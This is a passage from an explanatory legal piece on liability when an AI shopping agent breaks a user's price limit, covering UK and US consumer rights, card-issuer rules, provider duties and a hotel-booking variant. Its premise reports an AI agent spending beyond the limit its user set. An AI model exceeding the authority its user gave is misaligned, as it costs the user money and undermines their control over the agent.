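In the UK, the traveller can probably return the suitcase without proving anything about the agent, because the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let people cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The traveller would get back the £160 and the standard delivery charge, but may have to pay for the return.

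The US has no general right of this kind, so the traveller depends on the shop's returns policy. The shop can also argue that it has a valid contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

#### The card issuer

Under US law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Apparent authority exists when a person leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for them. The traveller gave the agent the card, and the shop had no way to see the limit of 120, so the issuer has a good argument for refusing a refund.

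British card holders face a similar question about whether the agent was acting for them. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card issuer share the shop's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. It doesn't help here because the shop did nothing wrong. If the listing had wrongly described the suitcase as cabin-sized, the traveller could claim from either the shop or the issuer.

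If an issuer refunds the traveller, it will usually try to recover the money from the shop under the card network's rules. The shop could then lose the money from the sale because of a mistake made by software it didn't choose. A signed record of what the user authorised, such as an AP2 mandate, would help settle that dispute.

#### The provider

The agent made the mistake, so its provider seems the natural one to pay. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid services to be carried out with reasonable care and skill, and exceeding a clear price limit seems to breach that duty. A user on a free tier has a less certain claim. In the US, the terms of service may cap the provider's liability or send disputes to arbitration, and few people would go to arbitration over $40.

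The AI AGENT Act would make the provider answerable to the FTC for ignoring instructions, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't determine when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss. Those questions would be even harder to answer for an instruction such as "book a good hotel in New York", because a user who gets an expensive room can't point to a limit that the agent broke.

#### The unsettled part

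A court could treat the agent like a human representative who exceeded their instructions. The traveller would usually owe the shop if the agent appeared to have authority. The court could instead treat the agent as a tool, as Genasci Smith and colleagues say the law does. The order would then be the traveller's own, as if they had clicked the wrong button. Under either approach, the traveller would usually have to pay first and might then have a claim against the provider.

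There is a good argument for making the provider pay by default when its agent breaks a clear limit. The provider can test the software and spread the cost of mistakes over millions of users, while the traveller can do neither. But the provider shouldn't have to pay when the user gave the wrong instruction, so this rule would also depend on reliable records of instructions.

Booking the wrong hotel would be harder to undo than buying the wrong suitcase, because the UK's 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover accommodation for specific dates. A British traveller whose agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong week has no automatic way out of the contract. They would have to persuade the hotel to make an exception, show that the payment was unauthorised, or claim the €420 from the agent's provider.
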